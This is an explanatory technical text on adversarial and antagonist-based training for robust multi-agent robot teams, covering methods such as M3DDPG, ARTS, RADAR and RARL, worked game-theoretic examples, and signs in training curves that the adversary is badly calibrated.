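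When a faulty player takes a different action from the one its policy chose, the training program probably credits the result to the chosen action, so all the players learn from wrong data. An adversary that alters motor commands could cause the same problem for robots that share a policy. The training program can avoid this by recording what the adversary did, which is easy in a simulator. A real team that keeps learning in a warehouse would first have to detect that a robot was no longer following its commands.

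## How can a learned adversary stand in for a robot that has failed?

When an adversary weakens a motor or falsifies a sensor, the robot still follows its own policy. But if robot 3's control software crashes and the robot drives back and forth across the aisle, its teammates have to cope with a robot that no longer does anything it learned in training. To train the team for this, engineers let the adversary control the whole robot. Unlike simulating wind or worn motors, this raises the questions of how many robots the adversary should control and whether the others can still learn anything.

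### Treating every teammate as an opponent

An early answer was to treat all of them as hostile. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, introduced a method known as M3DDPG. It builds on MADDPG, a standard MARL algorithm in which each robot has a policy and also a critic, a second network that exists only during training. The critic $Q_i$ estimates robot $i$'s future return from the observations and actions of all the robots. M3DDPG makes this estimate pessimistic by assuming that from the next step on, every other robot picks the action that hurts robot $i$ most:

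$$Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'_j,\;j\neq i}Q_i(s',a'_1,\dots,a'_N)\Big].$$

Finding that minimum exactly takes far too long when actions are continuous. M3DDPG instead starts from the actions the other robots would normally choose and moves each action one small step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest. In one version, the size of the step is a fraction $\alpha$ of the size of the action, so setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain MADDPG.

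Li and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for $\alpha$. In the version just described, even the largest value reduces a teammate's commanded force of 1.0 to 0.9 at worst. That is closer to slight motor wear in every teammate than to one teammate breaking down. The altered actions exist only in the calculation, so the robots don't misbehave during training.

The tests of M3DDPG used four simple simulated worlds, with two or three cooperating agents against one opponent, and a fixed set of 2,500 starting positions. In all four worlds, the cooperating agents scored highest when M3DDPG had trained them and MADDPG had trained their opponent, and lowest when the methods were swapped. Teams trained with M3DDPG also performed better against new opponents that learned from scratch to minimise the team's reward. But every teammate in these tests worked properly, so the results concern unfamiliar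 opponents and provide little evidence about failed partners.

M3DDPG takes only one small step, so it finds teammates' actions that are bad compared with similar actions but may miss much worse ones further away. *ROMAX* (2021), which proposes a more thorough search, points out that the single step gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. A robot trained this way can therefore underestimate how much its teammates could hurt it.

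A perfect search would create a different problem, because it can leave a robot with nothing to learn. Suppose robot 1 in the warehouse assumes that the other three will do whatever hurts it most. They can park across the aisle, and then robot 1 delivers nothing whether it drives forward, turns round or stands still. All its actions have the same value, so training can't favour any of them. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) reports that M3DDPG can be too pessimistic when agents have to cooperate fully or in part.

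### Can an adversary be too harmful to teach anything?

One hostile teammate can prevent learning. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this problem self-sabotage and illustrate it with a small game, adapted here to the warehouse. Robots 1 and 3 have to take a heavy crate out through one of two doors and succeed only if both choose the same door. Robot 3 can also block the aisle.

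| | Robot 3 goes to door A | Robot 3 goes to door B | Robot 3 blocks the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes to door A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Robot 1 goes to door B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that controls robot 3 blocks the aisle every time. Robot 1 then gets −1 at either door, so it never learns that always choosing door A is a weakness.

Lauffer and colleagues propose a rationality constraint, under which the adversary may use only policies that are a best response to some policy its partner could have. Blocking the aisle is never a best response, so the adversary has to go to a door. If robot 1 always chooses A, the adversary goes to B. Robot 1 therefore does best by choosing each door with equal probability, which earns 0.5 on average against any partner that satisfies the constraint.

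During training, the adversary has a practice partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to earn a high reward with the manipulator, so whatever it learns makes sense with at least one partner. The manipulator is meant to steer this learning towards behaviour that does badly with the robot under training.

The constraint suits a team that will meet unfamiliar but competent partners. It is less suitable for faults, because a robot whose battery dies in the aisle blocks the way, and no partner would rationally choose to do that. To prepare a team for dead batteries, engineers have to let the adversary behave irrationally, so they need another way to ensure that the other robots can still learn something useful. The simplest is to limit how many robots the adversary controls.

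### ARTS: some robots work and some do not

In 2020, Phan and colleagues took this approach in the Antagonist-Ratio Training Scheme (ARTS). Each robot has a protagonist policy that controls it when it works and an antagonist policy that controls it when it counts as failed. The antagonist ratio $R$ is the share of robots that antagonists control in a run, so with four robots and $R=0.5$, two work and two count as failed. The ratio stays fixed throughout training.

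For the four warehouse robots, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Create four protagonist policies, four antagonist policies and one value network $Q$, all with random initial settings, and an empty record of results.
2. Draw $N\times R$ robots at random to be the failed ones, for example robots 2 and 3. The others, robots 1 and 4, are working.
3. Give robots 2 and 3 their antagonist policies and robots 1 and 4 their protagonist policies.
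4. Let this mixed team operate in the simulator for one run.
5. Store what happened at every step, and add the outcome to the record.
6. Adjust $Q$ so that it better predicts the working robots' return from the current state and the actions of all four robots.
7. Adjust the protagonist policies of robots 1 and 4 to increase that return and the antagonist policies of robots 2 and 3 to decrease it.
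8. Go back to step 2 and draw a new team.

The reward has opposite signs for the two sides, so both can learn from the same value network, with the antagonists using $-Q$. In step 6 the program reduces the squared error

$$\big(r_t+\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2,$$

which is small when the value of this step equals the reward received plus the discounted value of the next step. The four policies that sat out the run (the antagonists for robots 1 and 4, and the protagonists for robots 2 and 3) stay as they were.

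RARL trains the robot and its adversary in turns, whereas ARTS updates both sides after every run and relies on the shared value network to keep either from getting ahead of the other. The antagonists have an advantage because each knows which of the other robots are antagonists, while a protagonist doesn't know which robots have failed.

ARTS doesn't aim for the worst case in every respect. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, describe the aim of methods like it in a form that comes to

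$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\min_{\nu}J_\theta(\pi,\nu)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ records which robots have failed. The team plans for the worst that failed robots can do, but only for an average draw of which robots fail. If losing robot 3 would be a catastrophe because it alone can lift heavy crates, ARTS still gives that failure no more than its normal share of the training runs.

### How many combinations of failures are there?

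Consider one working robot in a team of $N$. Its failed teammates can be any $N\times R$ of the other $N-1$ robots, so the number of possible sets is

$$\binom{N-1}{N R}.$$

With four robots and a ratio of one half, there are $\binom{3}{2}=3$ possible sets of antagonists. Training a separate group of antagonists for each set would be feasible for a team of four but not for a team of 16. ARTS needs only two policies per robot, however many sets there are.

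| Robots in the team | Failed robots | Sets of failed teammates that one working robot can face | Policies that ARTS trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 35 | 16 |
| 16 | 8 | 6,435 | 32 |

The saving depends on each policy generalising to combinations of working and failed robots that were rare or absent in training. Phan and colleagues trained for 5,000 runs. If half the robots fail, a team of four has 6 possible combinations, so each comes up about 830 times in training. A team of eight has 70, and each comes up about 70 times. A team of 16 has 12,870, so 5,000 runs would leave at least 7,870 untried. The ARTS experiments used teams of four and eight, where training could cover every combination, so they can't show how well the method generalises to new ones.

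A high ratio also gives each protagonist policy less training. In a team of four with $R=0.75$, only one robot follows its protagonist policy in each run, so each policy takes part in about 1,250 of the 5,000 runs.

### What happened in the simulated factory

Phan and colleagues tested ARTS in a simulated factory with a five-by-five grid of machines. Each robot has to complete four random tasks, each at a certain type of machine, and then leave by the exit. The robots travel along narrow conveyor belts and can pass one another only at hubs. The team earns 1 point for each finished task and 1 point for each robot that leaves with all its tasks done, and it loses 0.1 points per time step for each unfinished robot. A run lasts at most 50 steps.

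Teams with more working robots earn more points, so Phan and colleagues instead compared completion rates, the share of protagonists that finished their tasks and left. They repeated each training run 50 times, using two learning algorithms. In DQN, each robot learns the value of its own actions separately. QMIX adds a network that combines these values into a value for the team.

| Training | Completion rate during training, 4 robots |
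|---|---|
| QMIX, no antagonists | Close to 1 |
| QMIX, ratio 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| DQN, no antagonists | Improved much more slowly |
| DQN, ratio 0.75 | Close to 1 |
| Single protagonist, minimax learning | Slightly ahead in the first 1,000 runs, much worse after 3,000 |

The pattern was similar with eight robots, except that no robot trained using DQN without antagonists ever finished. This makes DQN a poor baseline for judging the benefit of antagonists, because we can learn little about failures from a team that cannot do the job with every robot working. QMIX without antagonists learned the job, so it is the fairer comparison.

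Antagonists made little visible difference to QMIX's progress in training. The difference appeared when Phan and colleagues mixed policies from separate training runs. They drew 50 pairs of protagonist and antagonist teams and ran each pair 100 times. Teams trained without antagonists, whether with DQN or QMIX, never exceeded a completion rate of 0.5 when three-quarters or more of the robots were antagonists. Teams trained at an antagonist ratio of 0.75 did much better. For example, with eight robots, DQN protagonists trained this way kept a completion rate above 0.6 when half or more of the team had failed.

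Training at 0.75 made these protagonists robust but hurt their performance in normal operation. They completed fewer tasks with helpful partners that had trained without antagonists than they did against antagonists. They were cautious and tended to keep away from every other robot, because antagonists approach protagonists to block their path and a protagonist cannot tell which robots are antagonists.

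The ratio alone explains much of this caution. For a working robot, the chance that a given teammate has failed is $NR/(N-1)$. In a team of four at $R=0.75$, that is $3/3$, so every other robot it meets in training is hostile and avoiding all of them is correct. In a team of eight it is $6/7$, or 86 per cent. The robots learn to avoid their teammates because training rewards it, but this behaviour is a mistake in a warehouse where robots seldom fail.

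With a lower ratio, the team can make the opposite mistake and trust a hostile teammate. Li and colleagues trained an ARTS-style baseline for StarCraft II battles in which one of four units could turn hostile. In one battle, the hostile unit moved forward, and two damaged units retreated as though an ally were coming to cover them. This left a third damaged unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it. Trusting an unknown teammate is reasonable when most are reliable, but it leaves the team vulnerable to a hostile one.

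### Training with a single protagonist

The last row of the table covers the extreme case in which all robots but one have failed. Minimax-Q, an algorithm for two-player games, could handle this in principle by assuming at each step that the antagonists choose their most harmful joint action. Each robot in the factory has six possible actions, so three antagonists have $6^3=216$ joint actions and seven have $6^7=279{,}936$. Checking every joint action at each learning step is too slow.

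QMixMax, which Phan and colleagues introduced alongside ARTS, avoids this search by training the antagonists with QMIX. QMIX requires the team's value never to fall when the value for one member rises. The best joint action is then just each member's own best action, and finding it means comparing 18 values for three antagonists or 42 for seven. The protagonist learns from

$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a_i}Q\big(s_{t+1},\langle a_i,a_{-i}\rangle\big),$$

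where $a_{-i}$ are the actions that the antagonists' own values pick out as most harmful. Because the protagonist chooses its reply after those actions are fixed, this estimate is somewhat more hopeful than a true worst case, in which the protagonist would have to commit first.

Like a simpler minimax version that used DQN for the antagonists, QMixMax led slightly early in training and then deteriorated. Its finished protagonists did poorly in all the tests, but its antagonists were very good at disrupting other teams.

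The number of antagonists can't fully explain QMixMax's decline, because ordinary ARTS at a ratio of 0.75 also leaves one working robot against three antagonists, and its completion rate approached 1. The minimax learning rule probably contributed, and the strength of QMixMax's antagonists may have too. Ordinary ARTS may also have trained too briefly to show the same decline, since a single-protagonist version of its successor declined in much longer training without any minimax rule.

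### RADAR: drawing the number of failures at random

That successor is RADAR (Resilient Adversarial value Decomposition with Antagonist-Ratios), introduced in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021). It addresses a weakness of ARTS, which requires engineers to choose the ratio before training. They rarely know how many robots will fail, and a team trained with one number of failures may do badly with another.

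RADAR divides training into phases of ten runs. At the start of each phase, the program draws a ratio between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It then draws a new set of failed robots for each run. RADAR returns to RARL's alternating updates, changing only the protagonists after one phase and only the antagonists after the next.

A varying number of failures makes it harder to give each robot credit for the team's result, because most networks that estimate a team's value need a fixed number of inputs. RADAR uses value decomposition, which writes the team's value as a plain sum of one value per robot. A sum can have any number of terms. Each side has its own sum:

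$$\sum_{i\in\text{pro}}Q_i\approx\frac{n}{N}\,G,\qquad \sum_{j\in\text{ant}}Q_j\approx-\frac{n}{N}\,G.$$

Here $n$ is the number of protagonists in the run, $N$ is the size of the whole team, and $G$ is the protagonists' return. A single sum over the whole team would be useless because the antagonists lose whatever the protagonists gain. The total is always zero, so the network could match it by assigning every action a value of zero.

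Phan and colleagues use the factor $n/N$ to normalise the return, because returns are larger when few robots have failed and those runs would otherwise count for more in training. Whether this works depends on how the task rewards the robots. If the return is 20 however many robots are working, four protagonists share 20 and a lone one is credited with $20/4=5$, so each gets 5 in both cases. If instead each working robot earns 5 points on its own, four of them have a return of 20, which the factor leaves unchanged, while a lone one has a return of 5, which the factor reduces to 1.25. The ratio between the two returns grows from 4:1 to 16:1. The factory seems closer to this second case, because each robot earns points by doing its own tasks, so the formula as printed may give less weight to runs with many failures.

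The experiments were larger than those for ARTS. Each training took 40,000 runs and was repeated 20 times. The factory now had 4 or 16 robots. A second task, predator-prey, had four hunters on a seven-by-seven grid or eight on a ten-by-ten grid, and half as many prey, which moved at random. To catch a prey, one hunter had to reach its square while another was within sight.

For testing, Phan and colleagues prepared 40 sets of partners in advance. Ten were cooperative, and the other thirty were antagonists that made up a quarter, a half or three-quarters of the team. They scored the protagonists by completion rate in the factory and by captures per protagonist in the hunt. A method's worst-case performance was its lowest average score against any of the 40 sets. The results compare RADAR with three ordinary MARL methods that train without antagonists:

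| Task | Robots | RADAR's worst-case performance | RADAR's performance with new cooperative partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, small grid | 4 | About level | Slightly lower |
| Predator-prey, large grid | 8 | Clearly higher | Slightly lower |
| Factory | 4 | Clearly higher | Slightly lower |
| Factory | 16 | Clearly higher | Higher |

Phan and colleagues expected larger teams to be more robust because they have more robots to compensate for a failure. In the factory, however, the ordinary methods became less robust as teams grew, and their worst-case performance was especially poor with 16 robots. One possible reason is that having more robots on narrow belts creates more places where a failed one can get in the way.

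RADAR's worst-case lead should be discounted somewhat. The 40 sets of test partners came from separate RADAR training runs with fixed ratios, so RADAR's protagonists had already trained against similar behaviour, while the ordinary methods had met no antagonists. The lowest score over the 40 sets may also not be the true worst case, because another set of antagonists might do more harm.

Comparisons between versions of RADAR avoid part of this problem, and they support the random ratio. In the four-robot factory, training without antagonists did better on average than a fixed ratio of one half, but in the 16-robot factory, with the same kind of tasks, the fixed ratio was clearly better. With a random ratio, RADAR ranked first or second in both, so engineers didn't have to find the right ratio for each team. Value decomposition also helped, as RADAR and most of its fixed-ratio versions clearly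 outperformed a version in which the robots learned their values independently.

The version with a single protagonist improved fastest at first, then peaked and gradually got worse. Phan and colleagues explain that the antagonists eventually learned to stall the one working robot. M3DDPG performed worst in every setting, and the researchers suggest that its pessimistic critic left it with almost nothing to learn from early in training. That fits the argument about the blocked aisle. M3DDPG may also have been held back because it was designed for continuous actions, while both tasks offer only a few discrete ones.

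RADAR draws every ratio of antagonists with equal probability, which amounts to assuming that about half the robots are out of order in an average run. That is a choice, although Phan and colleagues present RADAR as having no new settings to tune. Taken literally, the published rounding rule makes failures even more common. A team of four gets one, two, three or four antagonists with equal probability, and almost never has every robot working. If failures are rare, most of the training is on situations that will hardly ever arise, which may be part of why RADAR was slightly behind with cooperative partners in three of the four settings.

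### Does an antagonist behave like a broken robot?

A learned adversary can stand in well for a robot whose fault does active harm. The robots whose motors had failed in Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm had no goal, but they held the others back much as a saboteur would. A robot with a reversed sensor might repeatedly drive into its teammates' path. Engineers can't list all such behaviours, but an adversary that searches for harmful ones may find several they would have missed.

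Most broken robots probably just stop, and there the match is worse. Suppose robot 3 halts in the warehouse with parcels on board. Robot 1 can drive up and take over the parcels, or it can keep clear. The numbers are deliveries per run:

| | Robot 3 has stopped | Robot 3 works against the team |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes over the parcels | 8 | 3 |
| Robot 1 keeps clear | 6 | 6 |

Robot 1 learns to keep clear because that is better against an antagonist. The worst-case argument still holds, since the team delivers at least 6 parcels whatever robot 3 does. But if robot 3 has merely stopped, the team delivers two fewer parcels than it would by taking over the parcels. If a fraction $q$ of failures are harmful, taking over averages $8-5q$ deliveries, which is more than 6 when $q$ is below 0.4. Among accidental failures, $q$ could easily be lower than that.

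The factory experiments would not have revealed this loss. Each robot there has its own tasks, no other robot can take over those of a failed one, and the completion rate counts only the protagonists. A team can therefore score well just by staying out of the failed robot's way. In a warehouse, robot 3's parcels would still have to be delivered. The predator-prey experiments come closer to testing for the loss, because a hunter needs a partner nearby and has to find one that works.

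A team could also do worse with a stopped robot than with an antagonist. The worst-case argument rules this out only if the antagonist has found the most harmful behaviour available. Suppose robot 1 waits forever behind any robot that stands still. A perfect antagonist would discover this and stand still, but a learned one may have found early on that chasing robot 1 works well enough, in which case robot 1 never practises with a motionless teammate. In Lee and colleagues' StarCraft tests, training with teammates blanked out of view prepared a team for a missing unit far better than training against coordinated attacks on actions, which suggests that the difference between a learned antagonist and a perfect one matters in practice.

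Some antagonists also do more harm than any team can make up for. In the four-robot factory, they could block the entry path and keep the other robots out altogether. This case is realistic, because a robot that broke down at the entrance would do the same, but no policy can overcome it. The remedy is to add a second entrance, and training can at most reveal that the factory needs one.

One improvement would be to train with some failed robots that stop, some that move at random and some that work against the team. ARTS and RADAR could both do this with little change, because step 3 of the algorithm works with any policy in the failed robot's place. Engineers would then have to decide how often each kind of failure appears, which in the parcel example means guessing whether $q$ is above or below 0.4.

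### What later methods changed

ARTS and RADAR date from 2020 and 2021. Their experiments used small grid worlds, at most 16 simulated robots and policy networks with two layers of 64 units, so their completion rates don't show what current methods can achieve. But the problem they address persists. The 2025 study by Li and colleagues, with more than 82,000 experiments, found that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal conditions were often not robust under realistic uncertainties.

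Later work relaxed several of the original assumptions. The Bayesian method of Li and colleagues lets each robot estimate from experience which teammates have failed, so it doesn't have to guard equally against all of them. They also tested it with teammates that acted at random, as a robot with broken hardware or software might. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also puts the failed robot under separate control, but uses a learned switch to determine when a failure happens and which robot it affects. The policy that then controls that robot can be either random or worst-case, so the fault model includes robots that malfunction without working against the team.

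## How strong can the adversary be before training breaks down?

The difficulty of training depends on how strong each disturbance can be, as well as on the number of antagonists. Suppose robot 3 has to push a crate up a ramp, which takes a force of at least 0.5 for three steps in a row. Its motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the adversary subtracts up to $d$ from each one, and an untrained robot picks its commands at random.

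| Adversary's limit $d$ | Commands that still work | Chance that three random commands all work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 1 | 1 in 88 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.45 | 0.95 to 1 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 0.6 | None | Never |

Training can break down well before the adversary is strong enough to make the task impossible. The robot learns little from an adversary with a limit of 0.05, because a robot that pushes with a force of 0.6 is already safe from it. At a limit of 0.6, every command fails, so there is nothing to learn, as with the blocked aisle. At 0.45, a robot that always commands full force would succeed every time, but an untrained one earns a reward only about once in 64,000 tries.

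In RARL, the force available to the adversary determines its strength. Pinto and colleagues point out that more force concentrates training on worse outcomes, until learning becomes unstable. An adversary that is too strong seems to be a more common problem than one that is too weak. *LiRA* (2024), which proposes tuning the adversary's level automatically, reports that the adversary becomes dominant in most cases where training becomes unbalanced.

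### A one-step example

Engineers can limit the adversary's disturbances or, as in H-infinity control, penalize the adversary for them. The two approaches are closely related. For example, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) starts with a limit on the disturbances' average power and looks for a controller by first solving a version of the problem with a penalty.

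Suppose robot 1 is a distance $x$ from the centre of the aisle. It makes a correction $u$, a slippery floor shifts it by $w$, and the cost is

$$(x+u+w)^2+u^2-g\,w^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance from the centre afterwards, the second is the robot's effort, and $g$ sets how heavily disturbances are penalised. The robot picks $u$ to minimise the whole expression, and the adversary picks $w$ to maximise it.

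Start with the adversary. For a given $u$, the cost stops rising with $w$ when $2(x+u+w)=2gw$, which gives $w=(x+u)/(g-1)$. This is a maximum only if $g>1$. Putting it back into the cost leaves

$$k\,(x+u)^2+u^2,\qquad k=\frac{g}{g-1}.$$

The adversary has disappeared from the problem, and its whole effect is to make leftover distance $k$ times as expensive. The robot's best correction is then

$$u=-\frac{k}{1+k}\,x.$$

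For a robot that starts one unit from the centre, this gives:

| Price $g$ | Correction $u$ | Worst disturbance $w$ | Cost if no disturbance comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.57 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.1 | −0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

When the penalty on disturbances is too high for the adversary to use them, the robot corrects half the distance, because effort and distance are penalized equally. At a disturbance penalty of $g=4$, it corrects slightly more, which raises its own penalty on a dry floor by 2 per cent. The benefit is also small, because against the worst disturbance at $g=4$, the robot's penalty is 0.57 with this robust correction and 0.58 with the ordinary correction of −0.50.

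At $g=1.1$, the robot cancels almost all the distance because the adversary multiplies whatever is left. This raises the cost on a dry floor by 69 per cent but reduces the worst-case cost from 3.0 to 0.92.

Below $g=1$, increasing $w$ eventually adds more to the squared distance than to the adversary's penalty, so the cost has no upper limit whatever the robot does. At $g=1$, the cost stays bounded only if $u=-x$, because any other correction leaves a distance that the adversary can use to raise the cost without limit.

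### Why taking turns can fail

For every $g$ above 1, the example has a solution from which neither side gains by moving. Alternating training may still miss it. Suppose the adversary finds its best $w$ for the robot's current correction, the robot finds its best $u$ for that $w$, and so on. The robot's best reply is $u=-(x+w)/2$, so each round multiplies its distance from the solution by

$$-\frac{1}{2(g-1)}.$$

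With $x=1$ and a first correction of −0.50, the robot's corrections are:

| | $g=4$ | $g=1.5$ | $g=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −3.0 |
| After round 2 | −0.57 | −0.50 | 9.5 |
| After round 3 | −0.57 | −1.00 | −53 |
| Solution | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.92 |

At $g=4$ the robot and the adversary settle almost at once, at $g=1.5$ they cycle forever, and at $g=1.1$ they move further from the solution each round. They fail to settle in the last two cases because each reacts fully to a move that the other is about to abandon. If the robot goes only a tenth of the way towards its best reply each round, its distance from the solution at $g=1.1$ shrinks by 60 per cent per round instead of growing fivefold.

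Real robots act over many steps, where a bad policy can also make the machine itself unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in linear-quadratic systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control and the disturbance, and costs are squares. One of their examples is

$$x_{t+1}=2.7\,x_t-0.45\,u_t-0.15\,w_t,$$

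with a cost of $x_t^2+u_t^2-2.07\,w_t^2$ at every step. Left alone, the error $x$ grows 2.7-fold per step. The solution is for the controller to use about $u=5.5x$.

Zhang and colleagues first started from the controller $u=4.6x$, which shrinks the error to 63 per cent of its size at every step when there are no disturbances. But when they trained an adversary against this fixed controller, the system became unstable. This happened because a bigger push always increases the adversary's net gain, so training has no worst case to find. Under a constant push of size $w$, the error settles at about $0.41w$, which adds $3.6w^2$ per step to the controller's loss, while the adversary's penalty is only $2.07w^2$.

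Training then started from $u=6.6x$, which is strong enough that the adversary has a finite best reply. The adversary learned that reply, about $w=2.56x$. But training the controller against a frozen copy of this adversary made the system unstable again. The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of $2.07\times2.56^2x^2$, or about $13.6x^2$, per step, and because the game is zero-sum, the controller receives that amount as reward. A weak controller using $u=3x$ incurs penalties of only $10x^2$, so its net reward is positive and grows with the error. It therefore learns to let the error grow. RARL with capped forces and no penalty on them doesn't have this loophole, though it can still cycle.

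Zhang and colleagues propose repeatedly solving the adversary's problem fully and then moving the controller one small step. They prove that this method reaches the solution if the first controller already withstands its own worst disturbance. If it doesn't, they first adjust it using a measure from H-infinity control. After this adjustment, the controller that had started at $u=4.6x$ reached the solution even with simple alternating updates. The proof covers only linear systems. For neural network policies, it is a reason to start from a robust controller and take small steps, but it doesn't guarantee that this will be enough.

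### Paying the adversary to hold back

In a zero-sum game with capped disturbances, the adversary usually does best by applying the largest disturbance allowed. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) reports three problems this caused with one simulated car. Some policies became too cautious, and others never recovered from failures early in training. In the third case, the adversary always applied the maximum disturbance, and the car learned to handle little else.

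Ma and colleagues trained a car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary altered its acceleration and steering by up to 20 per cent of their maximum. The adversary received a bonus of 3 per step for each of the two disturbances that stayed below the limit, which makes the game non-zero-sum. The idea is that a weak car fails even under small disturbances, so the adversary can cause failures and still collect the bonus. As the car improves, the adversary gains more from stronger disturbances than it loses in bonus.

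Based on the published numbers, the bonus may also have taught the adversary to spoil the driving without causing a crash, which is gentler than what Ma and colleagues describe. The car earns at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for every step the car stays on the road. A crash gives the adversary 5 once and ends the run, so the adversary would gain more from a few more steps of driving.

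They combined the bonus with RARL and with fictitious self-play, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. They tested each policy in 500 runs per condition. The car trained with both the bonus and self-play had no collisions under extreme random disturbances or against a new adversary trained to beat it. When they limited how fast the car could steer or moved its axles, this combination again improved safety but earned slightly less reward.

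Most of the other adversarial versions did worse than ordinary training on both safety and efficiency, so adversarial training may make a team less reliable if the balance is wrong. Ma and colleagues chose the bonus of 3 because it gave the best results among several values, so another task would probably need a new search.

### Borrowing a stability condition from control theory

Other researchers restrict what both sides may learn. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) penalizes the adversary for the size of its disturbances and trains the controller with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The controller has to keep lowering that value.

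Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, object that this suits balancing better than walking, where the robot isn't supposed to come to rest. They keep the ordinary reward and add a penalty when the following condition fails:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')]-F(s)\le\tfrac12\big(\lambda^2\|w\|-\|r\|\big).$$

$F$ acts as the energy stored in the system, $w$ is the disturbance, $r$ is the reward signal, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly disturbances may affect that signal. Roughly, stored energy may rise only if a disturbance supplies it. The penalty applies to the adversary as well as the robot, so training discourages attacks that merely make the system unstable.

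The theorem requires $F$ to be positive and roughly proportional to the reward. But in the program, a neural network learns $F$ from estimates of how much better each action was than average, and these are often negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the trained policies, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

In the main one, Zhai and colleagues trained simulated robots with normal masses and then tested them with 100 combinations of lighter and heavier body parts. They counted the combinations in which the robot failed less than 2 per cent of the time:

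| Training | Single pendulum | Double pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59.2 | 36.3 | 66.7 | 14.6 |
| RARL | 72.8 | 40.6 | 82.5 | 20.4 |
| Random masses | 78.0 | 33.3 | 84.3 | 22.0 |
| Adversary with stability penalty | 77.1 | 44.1 | 87.3 | 38.4 |

The gain over RARL is large for Hopper and modest elsewhere. Training with random masses had the advantage of using the test conditions, but it performed best only on the single pendulum.

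In a second experiment, which tested strength more directly, Zhai and colleagues raised the adversary's maximum force from 1.3 to 5.8 in the simulator's units. On both pendulums, RARL's results collapsed beyond a certain force, while training with the penalty tolerated stronger adversaries. HalfCheetah's results hardly changed, as it is hard to knock over. Hopper's results went up and down with no clear trend, perhaps because a forward push unbalances a hopping robot more than a backward push does, so the direction of the force matters as well as its size. A safe limit for one robot is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another.

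*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller to satisfy a condition of this kind, then uses a separate program to verify that the controller satisfies it. Such a check would detect the gap between the theorem and the trained network in Zhai and colleagues' method.

### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

A price or a penalty needs tuning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, instead have the adversary maximise a ratio:

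$$\frac{\text{total cost to the robot}}{\text{total squared disturbance}}.$$

Training uses the logarithm of this ratio, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. If the adversary pushes 10 per cent harder, the squared disturbance rises by 21 per cent, so the cost must rise by more than 21 per cent. The robot can't control the size of the disturbances, so it learns only to reduce its cost.

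Lee and Lee tested this on two simulated robot arms, with ten training runs per method and random pushes at test time. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, the ratio method and RARL did about equally well. On Pusher, where an arm pushes an object to a target, RARL had higher costs that varied more between runs, and the ratio method had the lowest costs. The ratio method also kept costs low when they changed the joints' damping and gearing. Their version of RARL updated both the robot and the adversary at every step, so alternating updates can't explain its worse results on Pusher.

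The ratio may also cause the opposite error, an adversary that pushes too weakly. H-infinity control uses the same ratio but assumes that the system starts with no error, so there is no cost without a disturbance. A robot arm that starts away from its target has a cost even without a disturbance, so the adversary can raise the ratio by pushing very little. In the one-step example with $x=1$ and $u=-0.5$, a disturbance of 1 gives a ratio of 2.5 and a disturbance of 0.1 gives 61. Lee and Lee's training also adds random noise to the adversary's pushes, so the robot would meet some disturbances even if the adversary learned to do almost nothing. Engineers who use the method should still monitor the size of the learned pushes.

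### What to look for in the training curves

The return against the current adversary is hard to interpret alone, because it falls both when the adversary improves and when the robots get worse. It helps to plot the return without an adversary and the average size of the disturbances next to it. The mechanisms above should produce roughly these patterns:

| Problem | Return against the adversary | Return without an adversary | Disturbances |
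|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary too weak | Close to the return without one | Rises as in ordinary training | Have little effect |
| Adversary too strong | Drops early and stays near the minimum | Low too | Nearly always at the limit |
| Robots too cautious | Steady | Below that of ordinary training | Often at the limit |
| Adversary too predictable | Recovers well | Looks normal | At the limit, with the same pattern every run |
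| Cycling | Rises and falls as the sides take turns | May swing too | Change pattern from round to round |
| Unstable controller | Collapses suddenly | May look fine until then | Grow along with the robot's error |
| Ratio rewards tiny pushes | Merges with the return without one | Looks normal | Shrink towards zero |

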